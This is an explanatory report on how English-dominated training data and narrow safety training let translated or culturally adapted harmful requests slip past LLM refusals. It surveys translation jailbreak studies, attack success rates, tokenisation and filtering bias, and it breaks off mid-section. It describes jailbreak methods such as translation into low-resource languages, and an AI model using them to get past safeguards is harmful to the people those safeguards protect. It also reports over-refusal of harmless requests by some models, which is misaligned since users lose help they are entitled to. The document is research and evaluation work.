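# Cultural and linguistic bias in training data as a weakness that adversarial prompts exploit

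## Training text, safety training and adversarial prompts

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from huge collections of text dominated by English and a few cultures. Developers then train the models to refuse harmful requests, usually with examples from an even narrower range of languages and cultures. As a result, a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it once someone has translated it or replaced its American places and institutions with those of another country. This weakness, which researchers have studied since 2023, comes from how developers build and test models, not from any language or its speakers.

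### From text predictor to chat model

A chat model starts out as a text predictor. During pretraining, developers feed it an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web, and adjust it until it is good at predicting how a passage continues. It learns grammar and chemistry without being explicitly taught them, because both improve its predictions, and it learns them in whatever languages the text contains.

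The choice of training text largely determines what a model can do in a given language and what it knows about a given country, and developers choose very differently. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an American model pretrained mostly on text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Its developers kept a page only if an automatic classifier identified it as English with reasonable confidence. The Swiss model Apertus is near the other extreme. It was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

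After pretraining, the model can continue a text, but it doesn't yet behave like an assistant. Developers teach it to do so in post-training, where it first imitates example conversations and then learns from comparisons or scores which of several answers is better. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Some developers run it as a separate project. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam's developers filtered harmful material out of the pretraining text, trained a separate copy of the pretrained model on safety data, and then used that copy as one of two teachers for the final model.

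Language coverage shrinks from pretraining to post-training to safety testing. Apertus is a good example because its developers published the whole training recipe. Of the 1,811 languages in pretraining, 149 appear in post-training. More than half of the 4.2 million example conversations are multilingual or regional, but nearly all of those are ordinary chat and questions about Wikipedia articles. The two datasets that plainly deal with safety, one of them mixed with general chat, make up about 1.4% of the examples. The multilingual safety test covered 12 languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues admit that they tested fewer languages than they trained on.

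*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 top-ranking models whose developers had published a report. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five had reports that described multilingual safety training and red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to break a model before its release. Some developers may do this work without reporting it, so five is a minimum.

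Safety training also reflects culture, because people decide what counts as harmful. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which is also used in South-East Asia as an insult for people of Asian descent who seem Westernised. A team that writes its safety examples in one country can easily leave out such a word.

Many developers then add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts or responses for harm. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this layering of safeguards as a common strategy, since if one fails, another may still catch the problem. The Apertus team relies heavily on it. Anyone can download Apertus and train the refusals out of it, so the team did not try to make the model itself resistant to jailbreaks and left that to whoever runs it in a product. Guard models also learn from text and can have language gaps too.

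### Abilities that reach further than refusals

An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is an input written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Many are elaborate, but a plain translation of a request also counts if someone made it to get around a refusal.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why adversarial prompts work. The first is competing objectives, where the prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalisation, where safety training "fails to generalize to a domain for which capabilities exist". This second explanation is the central hypothesis about language and culture.

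Pretraining covers a very wide range of text, so the model learns to read and write in many languages. Safety training covers a much smaller range, so the model learns to refuse mainly requests that resemble the training examples. When a harmful request is in a language that was common enough in pretraining for the model to learn it, but rare or absent in safety training, the model can still answer but refuses less reliably or not at all. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes a multilingual ability that models acquire in pretraining and that later safety tuning fails to regulate.

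The hypothesis implies that the danger shouldn't simply grow as a model's grasp of a language shrinks, because a harmful answer takes some skill. A model that barely understands a request is more likely to produce a deflection, a response that neither refuses nor fulfils it. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, one of the first experiments with translated requests, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found this pattern among the languages with the least training text, where those that drew the most confused replies drew fewer harmful ones.

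Making models bigger therefore won't fix the problem by itself. Wei and colleagues argued that scale could make it worse, because new abilities keep opening up areas that safety training hasn't reached. They called for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that improvements come increasingly from post-training, so a developer can widen the mismatch there as well as in pretraining.

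All this is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a prominent one, but notes that researchers don't yet understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

### Changing a request without changing its intent

To test the idea, researchers have to change the form of a request without changing its intent. In a mild example, a pupil in England asks a chatbot how to sneak notes into an A-level history exam.

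The obvious thing to vary is the language. In direct translation, a tester puts the question into Greek and changes nothing else. Much multilingual safety testing has worked this way, although the result is a little odd, because the question is now in Greek but still about an English exam.

The same Greek question could also be written in Latin letters, as people often do in text messages, in Cypriot dialect, or with half of the words in English. A Greek speaker would still understand it, but a model may have seen far less text of that kind.

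The tester can also change the cultural setting, for example by replacing the A-level with the Panhellenic exams, which decide university places in Greece, and adjusting the details to match. This is called cultural adaptation, or transcreation, and it changes the places, institutions and norms to those of the target culture while keeping the intent the same. The setting can change independently of the language. A tester can ask about the Panhellenic exams in English, which allows a study to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the setting.

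Finally, the tester can vary the group that a request concerns. The question about hidden notes isn't about any group, so suppose instead that the pupil wants help with a false rumour that pupils at a rival school cheated. The tester can replace the rival school with pupils from another town or of another religion. The aim is still to smear someone, but a model might refuse for one group and comply for another.

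Keeping a request's intent fixed while adapting it to another language is difficult. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a collection of test prompts in up to 60 languages by cutting the harmful words out of English requests, translating the rest, and filling the gaps with either generic or local content. They warn that a local name, such as that of an extremist group, can make a request more serious than the English original. In that case, a higher rate of harmful answers would be stronger evidence of a weakness than it appears, while a lower rate may only reflect that the request was more obviously harmful.

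### Counting harmful answers

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully instead of refusing. Suppose a model answers 4 of 200 harmful requests in English and refuses the rest, a rate of 2%. Testers then translate the same requests into another language, and the model answers 30, or 15%. The rate has risen by 13 percentage points. It is also 7.5 times as high, but that ratio alone makes the change sound like a collapse, when the model still gave no harmful answer to 170 of the 200 requests.

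Those 170 cases may not all be refusals. If the model refused 130 requests and misread the other 40, giving irrelevant replies, its refusal rate has fallen by 33 points, from 98% to 65%, while its attack success rate has risen by only 13. The remaining 20 points are deflections, the replies to the misread requests. Studies that report refusals can therefore give a very different impression of the same model from studies that report harmful answers.

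Real safety gaps between English and other languages can go in either direction. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a later version of Olmo on 200 harmful requests and found an attack success rate of 0% in the original English and 13.7% on average in translation. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. On average, Olmo gave harmful answers to the translated requests more than twice as often as Llama, so testing only in English would have wrongly suggested that Olmo was safer.

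A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything, so careful studies measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues paired their harmful prompts with harmless versions in closely matching wording. (For the exam question, the harmless version might ask how to bring notes into an exam that allows them.) Averaged over the languages tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered no more than 0.5% of the plain harmful requests, but it refused between 32% and 45% of the harmless versions. Those refusal rates probably overstate the model's over-refusal, because human raters agreed that a harmless version was in fact harmless only 65% of the time.

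### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

If mismatched generalisation is right, refusals should weaken in languages with less training text. To check, researchers sort languages into resource tiers by how much text is available for training. The most common scheme goes by a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl:

| Resource tier | Share of Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|
| High | above 1% |
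| Medium | 0.1% to 1% |
| Low | below 0.1% |

Deng and colleagues used these cut-offs in 2023, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) still uses them. The tiers measure only the amount of text on the web, so Bengali falls in the low tier despite having some 285 million native speakers.

They are also only a stand-in for the makeup of a model's actual training text. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, use Common Crawl because developers seldom disclose what a particular model was trained on. This substitute can mislead for a model such as Qwen3, which comes from a Chinese company. As Yoo and colleagues point out, its training text probably contains more Chinese than Common Crawl would suggest. Studies also classify languages differently. Arabic is high-resource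 in the 2023 experiments of Yong and colleagues, who used another scheme, but medium-resource in those of Deng and colleagues.

The tiers are rough, but refusal rates do differ between them. Aziz and colleagues tested three open models of modest size in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent.

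That is what the hypothesis predicts, but other results complicate it. Llama's weakness in English doesn't fit. And if a shortage of foreign text in pretraining were the only cause, translation should weaken Apertus less than Olmo. On one of the two test sets of Neuwinger and colleagues it does, raising the attack success rate by 4.5 points for the larger Apertus model and 13.7 for Olmo. On the other set, the rate rises more for Apertus, by 11 points against 7.9. Pretraining on more languages makes a model more capable in those languages, but its refusals must come from something other than that added text.

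When Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on safety examples in many languages, the models' safety also improved in languages missing from the examples, by nearly as much as in the languages included. So refusals do generalise across languages, at least when the training covers enough of them. The gap in safety between languages looks like a matter of degree that developers can reduce.

### Attackers and ordinary speakers

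An attacker doesn't need to know a language to exploit gaps in a model's safety training in that language. Free tools can translate the request and the answer, so anyone can exploit a gap in any language.

Deng and colleagues distinguish deliberate attacks from what they call the unintentional scenario, in which people write to a chatbot in their own language and get past its safeguards without trying to. In their opening example, a question about self-injury, the ChatGPT of 2023 withheld a harmful answer in two high-resource languages but tended to give an unsafe one in a medium-resource and a low-resource language. The person asking such a question may be in distress. Yong and colleagues cite an estimate that around 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages.

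These speakers have little way of knowing how well a model's safety training covers them. In their survey, Yong and colleagues ask developers to disclose which languages their safety training leaves out, so that people can decide whether to rely on the model.

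## What language models inherit from unbalanced training text

Pretraining, which comes before safety training, exposes a model to far more text in some languages than in others, and to far more text about some countries and groups. It leaves the model with a weak command of some languages, default values and assumptions from the cultures that wrote most of the text, and stereotypes about particular groups and dialects. People often call all three "bias", but the evidence for each differs, and much of it does not concern refusals.

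### Which languages are on the web

The web archive Common Crawl publishes page counts by language. In its July 2026 crawl, English was the main language of 40.6% of pages, Turkish of 1.35%, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65%, according to Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*. Many other languages have much smaller shares. Tagalog accounts for 0.010%, according to the multilingual benchmark *M-GATE* (2026), because so much of the Philippine internet is in English.

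As that example suggests, a language's share of the web can be very different from its share of speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two, using a slightly earlier crawl:

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% |
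| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The imbalance doesn't only favor English, since German and Japanese are even more over-represented for their number of speakers. Arabic has about a sixth of the pages its number of speakers would suggest. Ready-made datasets are more skewed. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, 57.4% of the data by volume is in English alone, and another 29.8% is in mixtures that include English.

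These counts are rough, despite the decimals. Common Crawl's automatic detector can identify 160 languages, and the table counts only the main language of each page. A page with two sentences therefore counts as much as one with a whole novel, and languages outside the 160 don't appear in the table.

Developers then select and reweight the pages, and very few publish the result. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models against a fixed list of criteria. Only two met the criterion for disclosing the mix of languages in pretraining. None of the 14 most open entries met it, even though their developers had released training code and data. The criterion is strict, so some of them may have given partial figures. Still, people who attribute a model's behaviour to its language mix usually have to guess what that mix was.

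### What filters remove

Developers clean web text before they train on it. Some use blocklists, which drop any page that contains a listed word, and others use classifiers that score a page for toxicity or quality. Both kinds of filter can remove one community's writing more often than another's without anyone intending it.

The effect is easy to see in C4, an English corpus made from Common Crawl, because copies exist with and without its blocklist. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find documents in African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak and that has its own grammatical rules. By their counts, the blocklist removes about 8% of all documents but 37% of those in African American Language.

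But the classifier makes many mistakes. When three native speakers checked a sample, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, and in only 23% of those the classifier was most confident about. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Some of what the blocklist removed was probably spam, and the 37% figure is rough at best.

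Newer filters don't clearly do better. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Oddly, two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as an example of good writing.

Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) collected English sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged and identified the groups they mentioned. Among these sentences, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary had flagged 61% of those that mentioned women, 47% of those that mentioned men and 99% of those that mentioned Central Americans. A toxicity classifier had flagged only 8% of the sentences that mentioned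 Central Americans.

Many of the sentences about Central Americans may have come from pornographic pages. If so, training on those pages would teach a model to associate Central Americans with sex, but removing them would leave it with less text about Central Americans.

Two annotators read 500 of the study's sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure isn't an error rate for the web as a whole.

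In many languages, developers don't select text for quality in the same way. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues used FineWeb-2, a collection of web text in languages other than English. They kept only the best 10% or 33% of the documents in 20 high-resource languages and sampled at random in all the others. Random sampling doesn't favour a standard dialect, but it means the model learns those languages from whatever text is available, which sometimes isn't much. FineWeb-2 has six and a half times as many documents in Dutch as in Hindi, although Hindi has many times more speakers.

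### How tokenisers split languages

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build this vocabulary by merging character sequences that often occur together in a sample of text. A common English word usually becomes a single token, while a word from a language that was rare in the sample breaks into short pieces, sometimes single bytes. In many scripts, one letter takes two or three bytes.

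Researchers express the difference as a premium, which is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in its English version. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, measured it on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Bengali needed up to 6.9 times as many tokens as English in older tokenisers, but 1.69 times as many in the newest commercial one, from 2024. Amharic's premium fell much less, from 10.0 to 6.8.

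OpenAI kept that 2024 tokeniser for GPT-5. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) found that it had a median premium of 1.88 across some 20 African languages. The highest premium was 8.92, for a text in the West African script N'Ko. Even the best of the 11 tokenisers compared, the one for Google's Gemma 4, had an average premium of 2.38, but a few very high values raise that average, so it isn't comparable with the median. Somide counted tokens per word, which exaggerates the premium for languages that express a whole phrase in one word.

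Some open models have higher tokenisation premiums than OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bengali's premium is 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokeniser and about 4.5 with those of the open models Qwen2.5 and Mistral, according to *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026). *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that, among languages with fewer speakers, those written in Latin letters tend to have low premiums and those in other scripts high ones. The premium for Tamasheq, a Berber language, drops sharply when the text changes from the Tifinagh script to Latin letters. But script doesn't explain every high premium, since Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with many accents, had the highest GPT-4o premium in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*.

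For users, more tokens mean higher bills, slower answers and less room for text in a conversation. It's harder to tell whether the splitting also makes a model less capable. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared the amount of splitting with the accuracy of ten models in five subjects. According to *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), it found that more splitting predicted lower accuracy across 16 African languages. However, a language that was rare in the tokeniser's sample was probably rare in pretraining too, so the lower accuracy may be due as much to thin pretraining coverage as to the splitting.

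### Plenty of text, few labelled examples

A language can have a lot of text and still lack the labelled text developers need for safety training. Persian has a corpus of 72.9 billion tokens, and Mortazavi and colleagues consider its web text sufficient for substantial pretraining, so they object to calling Persian "low-resource". After reviewing 34 Persian text resources, they describe the language as short of annotated text, meaning text people have labelled for a particular purpose.

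Relative to its share of the web, Persian has a good deal of text labelled for grammar and for names in the news, but less for testing whether one sentence follows from another, for specialist subjects, and for varieties other than standard Iranian Persian. It is also short of preference data, the comparisons between answers that developers use in post-training, partly to teach a model when to refuse.

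Persian is a medium-resource language by its share of web pages. A researcher who sorts languages by that share would expect models to perform reasonably well in Persian, and in ordinary conversation they may. Safety training could still be much weaker in Persian than this classification suggests, unless refusals carry over from other languages, as they did in experiments by Neuwinger and colleagues.

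### Default values and assumptions

A model can be fluent in a language without being familiar with the people who speak it. Câmara summarises earlier research as showing that the opinions a model reflects tend to be those of the populations that dominate its pretraining text. That research dates from 2023, and the results of newer tests are more mixed.

In *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026), Chang, Qu and Li asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom, which it gave in English. For each concept, they requested 20 metaphors from each of five countries (the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil) and another 20 with no country named. A second model converted each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which let the researchers measure how similar any two were. They checked whether the metaphors with no country named were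 more similar to the American ones than to those from the other four countries.

In six of these 20 comparisons, the unlabelled metaphors were closer to the American ones, and five of those six concerned death and time. In two others, the unlabelled metaphors for success were closer to the Japanese ones and those for freedom were closer to the Brazilian ones. The remaining 12 showed no significant difference. Gemini therefore has an American default only on some subjects, and this may be partly because every answer was in English.

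In *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models*, Celli and Samal (2025) looked for national differences in accounts of history. They had three Chinese and three American models fill in a table describing five countries from 1600 to 2000, using codes for features such as the size of the territory and the basis of the elite's power. The Chinese models tended to attribute the elite's power to force, and the American models tended to attribute it to wealth.

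The contrast is striking, but the study is weak evidence for it. Each model answered only once, and one of the "American" models is a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity modified to remove censorship. DeepSeek-R1 itself was among the three Chinese models, so these two should have given similar answers. They did on population and social structure, but their answers about the basis of power agreed only weakly, as did even their answers about the size of territories, where the correlation was 0.27. Either Perplexity's changes affected much more than censorship, or the single answers contain a lot of noise.

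A much larger study, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, led newspapers to report in July 2026 that Claude is friendlier in some languages than in others. Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed 309,815 conversations with three of its models in 20 languages, all involving subjective tasks such as giving advice or feedback. Claude itself labelled each conversation for the presence of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, then reduced the 339 values to four scales based on which ones tend to appear together.

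The scale from warmth to rigour was one of the two that varied most between languages. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked and praised people's ideas more, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

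The four scales account for only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. Claude also did the labelling, so some of the difference between languages could come from how it reads Hindi or Russian. Anthropic doesn't know the cause, but suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, or that some languages have a larger share of professional writing in the training text. It also isn't sure how much of the variation is a fault, because polite conversation differs between languages.

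A model's default values don't have to come from pretraining. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles called a constitution. Particular groups of people write such documents, and the resulting models may reflect their cultural perspectives, as Pourdavood points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* Using more balanced web text in pretraining wouldn't prevent this.

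### Stereotypes and caricatures

More text from or about a group helps only if the text is good. Deas and colleagues' annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts that did contain features of African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies using the dialect on their social media accounts. At least 12% of the documents that the classifier had labelled as African American Language also overlapped with hip hop lyrics, which differ from how people normally talk to a chatbot.

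The annotators also rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but that figure means little because they agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict. Deas and colleagues suggest that poor representation in training text may reinforce the discriminatory behaviour that Hofmann and colleagues, among others, found in language models in 2024. That's a reasonable guess, but their study didn't trace the training text's effect on any model.

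The metaphor test showed a milder kind of stereotype. When Chang and colleagues asked for Indian metaphors about death, 17 of the 20 answers used the image of a clay pot that breaks and lets the air inside rejoin the sky. For China, most answers described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Both images are authentic, one from Hindu philosophy and the other from an old Chinese idiom, and neither is an insult. But the researchers had asked for metaphors without clichés, and the model's answers were much more varied when no country was named. Naming India seems to have limited the model mostly to one idea about death.

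### Which inheritances could change refusals

Thin coverage has the most obvious connection to refusals, since mismatched generalisation predicts weaker refusals where safety examples are scarce. But it can also produce confused replies. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested commercial models on a small set of single translated requests. The language affected how often the replies made sense but had no significant effect on how often they were harmful.

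Tokenisation might contribute to this weakness, since a dangerous word could be harder for a model to recognise when it is split into eight tokens than when it is a single token. But the tokeniser studies measured cost, length or accuracy, not refusals.

There is indirect evidence of how filtering affects refusals. Stranisci and colleagues ran the sentences that the pretraining filters had flagged through three guard models. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 30% of those that mentioned women and 19% of those that mentioned men, and the other two showed a similar gap. In a product, such a flag can block a harmless conversation. A model trained on text without a community's insults may also fail to detect them in a request, but the study didn't test for that.

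Older evidence links stereotypes more directly to harmful answers. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, put harmful questions to nine small open models, with 74 questions for each of 11 cultures. The questions came from a common pool and differed only in the culture they named. Averaged over the models, 19% of the answers were harmful when the question named American culture and 28% when it named one of the other ten. When the researchers spread the questions over a longer conversation, the gap disappeared, with 45% for American culture and 42% for the others. They had selected questions that most of the models answered harmfully, so these percentages overstate how often the models would give harmful answers in ordinary use, and developers have long since replaced all nine models.

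Studies have so far shown that default values affect only the content of a model's answers. The metaphors, historical tables and conversations about business plans weren't harmful requests, and a model can be warmer in Hindi without being easier to misuse. Of the four scales in Anthropic's study, the one from deference to caution is the most relevant to safety. Claude was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic, but this scale was one of the two that varied least between languages. Anthropic's separate safety evaluations have found that Claude handles sensitive requests differently across languages, but nobody has yet shown that the two findings are connected.

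## Refusal rates when a request is translated

The simplest test of mismatched generalisation is to translate a request directly into another language. Two teams tried this in October 2023, and both found more harmful answers in languages with less training text. Later studies, which used more models and more careful measures, have found the same pattern in some models and the opposite in others.

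### The first experiments

For their test of GPT-4, Yong and colleagues took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set, and put them into 12 languages with Google Translate. They translated GPT-4's replies back into English and labelled each one by hand as a harmful answer, a refusal or unclear. The first three columns below are averages over the four languages in each tier:

| Language of the request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear reply | Harmful answer in at least one of the four languages |
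|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | n/a |
| High-resource | 3.4% | 95.2% | 1.4% | 11.0% |
| Medium-resource | 8.3% | 88.7% | 3.1% | 21.9% |
| Low-resource | 35.2% | 21.3% | 43.5% | 79.0% |

The 79% figure that made the study famous is in the last column. It counts a request as successful if it worked in any of the four low-resource languages, so the attacker had four tries, compared with one in English. In a single low-resource language, the rate was between 16% and 53%. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a 2026 literature review, still quotes the 79% without this qualification, as the success rate of translating prompts into low-resource languages.

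If success in one language were independent of success in another, four attempts at these rates would succeed at least once about 84% of the time. The actual figure is close to that, so a request that GPT-4 refused in one low-resource language was nearly as likely as any other to succeed in the next.

The unclear replies were deflections, in which GPT-4 repeated phrases, misread the request, or just translated it back into English. Labelling by hand mattered because some automatic graders count any reply without a refusal as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the same translated attacks on three models scored 96.0% with one grading method and 2.7% with another.

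The harmful answers were also less useful to an attacker than the rate suggests. A popular English jailbreak text worked on 56% of the requests, and GPT-4's answers to it were more detailed and technical than its answers to the translations. Yong and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-4 wrote better in English.

Deng and colleagues avoided machine translation of the requests. They built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English that native speakers translated into nine other languages, three from each resource tier. They sent these to ChatGPT and GPT-4, translated the replies into English with Google Translate, and had GPT-4 grade them. The attack success rates were:

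| Language of the request | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource | 14.9% | 10.2% |

The study's best-known finding is that harmful answers are about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource languages other than English. Compared with English, they were 24 times as likely for ChatGPT and 11 times as likely for GPT-4, but those ratios are large mainly because the English rates are close to zero.

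The steady rise in ChatGPT's rate of harmful answers from tier to tier depends on one of the three low-resource languages. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 28.3% of the requests in that language. Its average for the other two was about 8.3%, which is lower than its average for the medium-resource languages.

Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4, but their combined attack success rates for low-resource languages were very different. Yong and colleagues reported 79.0% over four languages, and Deng and colleagues reported 22.9% over three. The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference. One language that both teams tested had almost the same rate in each study (13.3% and 12.7%), but Yong and colleagues classed it as medium-resource and Deng and colleagues as low-resource. Most of the languages that Yong and colleagues classed as low-resource were much rarer on the web.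 The teams also used different requests and translation methods.

A third test set from 2023, XSafety, gave a similar result. *All Languages Matter* (2023) used it to test four models, and all were much less safe in other languages than in English. The paper describes the three least safe languages as very low-resource in pretraining data, although one of them is high-resource by its share of Common Crawl.

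### Counting only what a model handles safely in English

A model that gives harmful answers in every language has a safety problem that translation didn't cause. If testers pool all of its harmful answers, they can't tell this general problem from one caused by translation. Subtracting the rate of harmful answers in English from the translated rate only partly solves this, because a model that is already unsafe in English has less room to get worse.

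For *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), Welo Data, which sells multilingual evaluation to AI developers, tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages and collected more than 210,000 replies. In the models that lost the most safety in translation, the rate of unsafe replies rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. In another group it rose by less than 6 points, but only because those models were unsafe across languages. Judged by the rise alone, they would have ranked among the best.

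*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) excludes any request that a model answered unsafely in English, then measures the bypass rate, which is the share of the remaining requests that the model answers unsafely in translation. The study seems to develop Welo Data's analysis and, like it, covers ten models and 79 languages. The mean bypass rate across languages was between 21.9% and 44.4%, depending on the model, whereas the 2023 figure of 79% came from trying one language after another.

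Even a conditioned rate doesn't measure the effect of translation alone. A chatbot's output is partly random, so it may refuse an English request once and answer it the next time. If testers try each request only once in English and once in translation, some of the apparent bypasses would also have happened if they had repeated the request in English.

Another difficulty is that translation software handles some languages badly and can produce degenerate output, such as the same word over and over. Migone found that bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, and that the ten models largely shared this pattern. But translation quality also varied between families, so part of the shared pattern may come from the software instead of the models' safety training. The models did differ significantly in how closely they followed the pattern, and those differences remained after every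 control Migone applied. Bad translations are a less likely explanation for these differences, since a request is equally garbled for every model that receives it.

The study's ranking of models is its least reliable result. Migone conditioned on English safety in three ways, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same replies, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method.

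An invented example with two models and 100 requests shows how this can happen. In English, model A handles 90 safely and model B handles only 60, all of which are among A's 90. After translation, A gives harmful answers to 27 of its 90 and B to 15 of its 60. A's bypass rate is 30% and B's is 25%, so B looks safer.

The comparison changes when it includes only the 60 requests that both models handled safely in English. Of A's 27 bypasses, 12 are among these 60, and the other 15 are among the 30 harder requests that only A had refused. A's rate falls to 20%, while B's is still 25%, so A looks safer. The first calculation included the harder requests in A's rate, which rose because A failed half of them in translation, but excluded them from B's rate because B had already failed them all in English. Neither calculation is wrong, but a ranking based on only one of them would be misleading.

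### Separating the model, the request and the language

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) analyses refusals with item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. When pupils sit different exams, a low mark may mean a weak pupil or a hard exam, so these models estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the paper, the test-takers are language models and the questions are harmful requests.

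The Stanford team tested 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on MultiJail's 315 requests in all ten languages. They ran most of the models at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations in total, and repeated every request ten times in each. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million replies. Overall attack success rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

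The team's formula for the probability of a safe reply is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when x is zero and approaches 100% as x grows. The first pair of brackets describes the model and the second describes the difficulty of the request. The table defines each symbol and gives invented values for one model and one request:

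| Symbol | Meaning | In English | In translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | 2 | 2 |
| θ | How safe the model is in general | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| δ | How much safer (above zero) or less safe (below zero) this model is in this language | 0 | −0.2 |
| β | How hard it is to handle the request safely in English | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| γ | How much harder requests are in this language in general | 0 | 0.3 |
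| τ | How much harder this particular request is in this language | 0 | 0.5 |

In English, the formula gives σ(2 × [1.5 − 0.5]) = σ(2), so the model replies safely 88% of the time. In translation, the model's side falls to 1.3 and the difficulty rises to 1.3. These cancel, so the probability of a safe reply is σ(0), or 50%. If τ were zero, it would be 73%.

An attack success rate would show only that harmful replies rose from 12% to 50%. The formula shows that much of the rise is specific to this request, perhaps because a word was mistranslated. A developer could then check that word before retraining the model on the whole language.

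The values δ, γ and τ are defined as zero in English, the reference language. In any other language, adding 0.3 to γ and subtracting 0.3 from every τ leaves all the predictions the same, so the replies alone aren't enough to tell whether the language is hard or the individual requests are. Zhang and colleagues resolve this by holding τ close to zero for 40 anchors, which are requests that seem about equally hard in every language.

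Choosing the anchors is the weakest step. In simulations with known answers, the team's method worked well when translation made some requests harder and others easier. But when translation made half of all requests harder and none easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable, which is worse than picking them at random. In simulations based on the real estimates, 2.5% to 27% were unsuitable.

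The formula can predict replies that weren't used to fit it. Zhang and colleagues removed one language at a time, fitted the formula to the others, and used it to predict the missing replies. Given one safe and one harmful reply, the formula rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 87.5% of the time. Simpler methods based on each language's average did no better than chance. The formula was less useful for a new family of models, where looking up how other models had responded to the same request in the same language did slightly better (86.3% against 83.4%).

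### Models that fail most often in English

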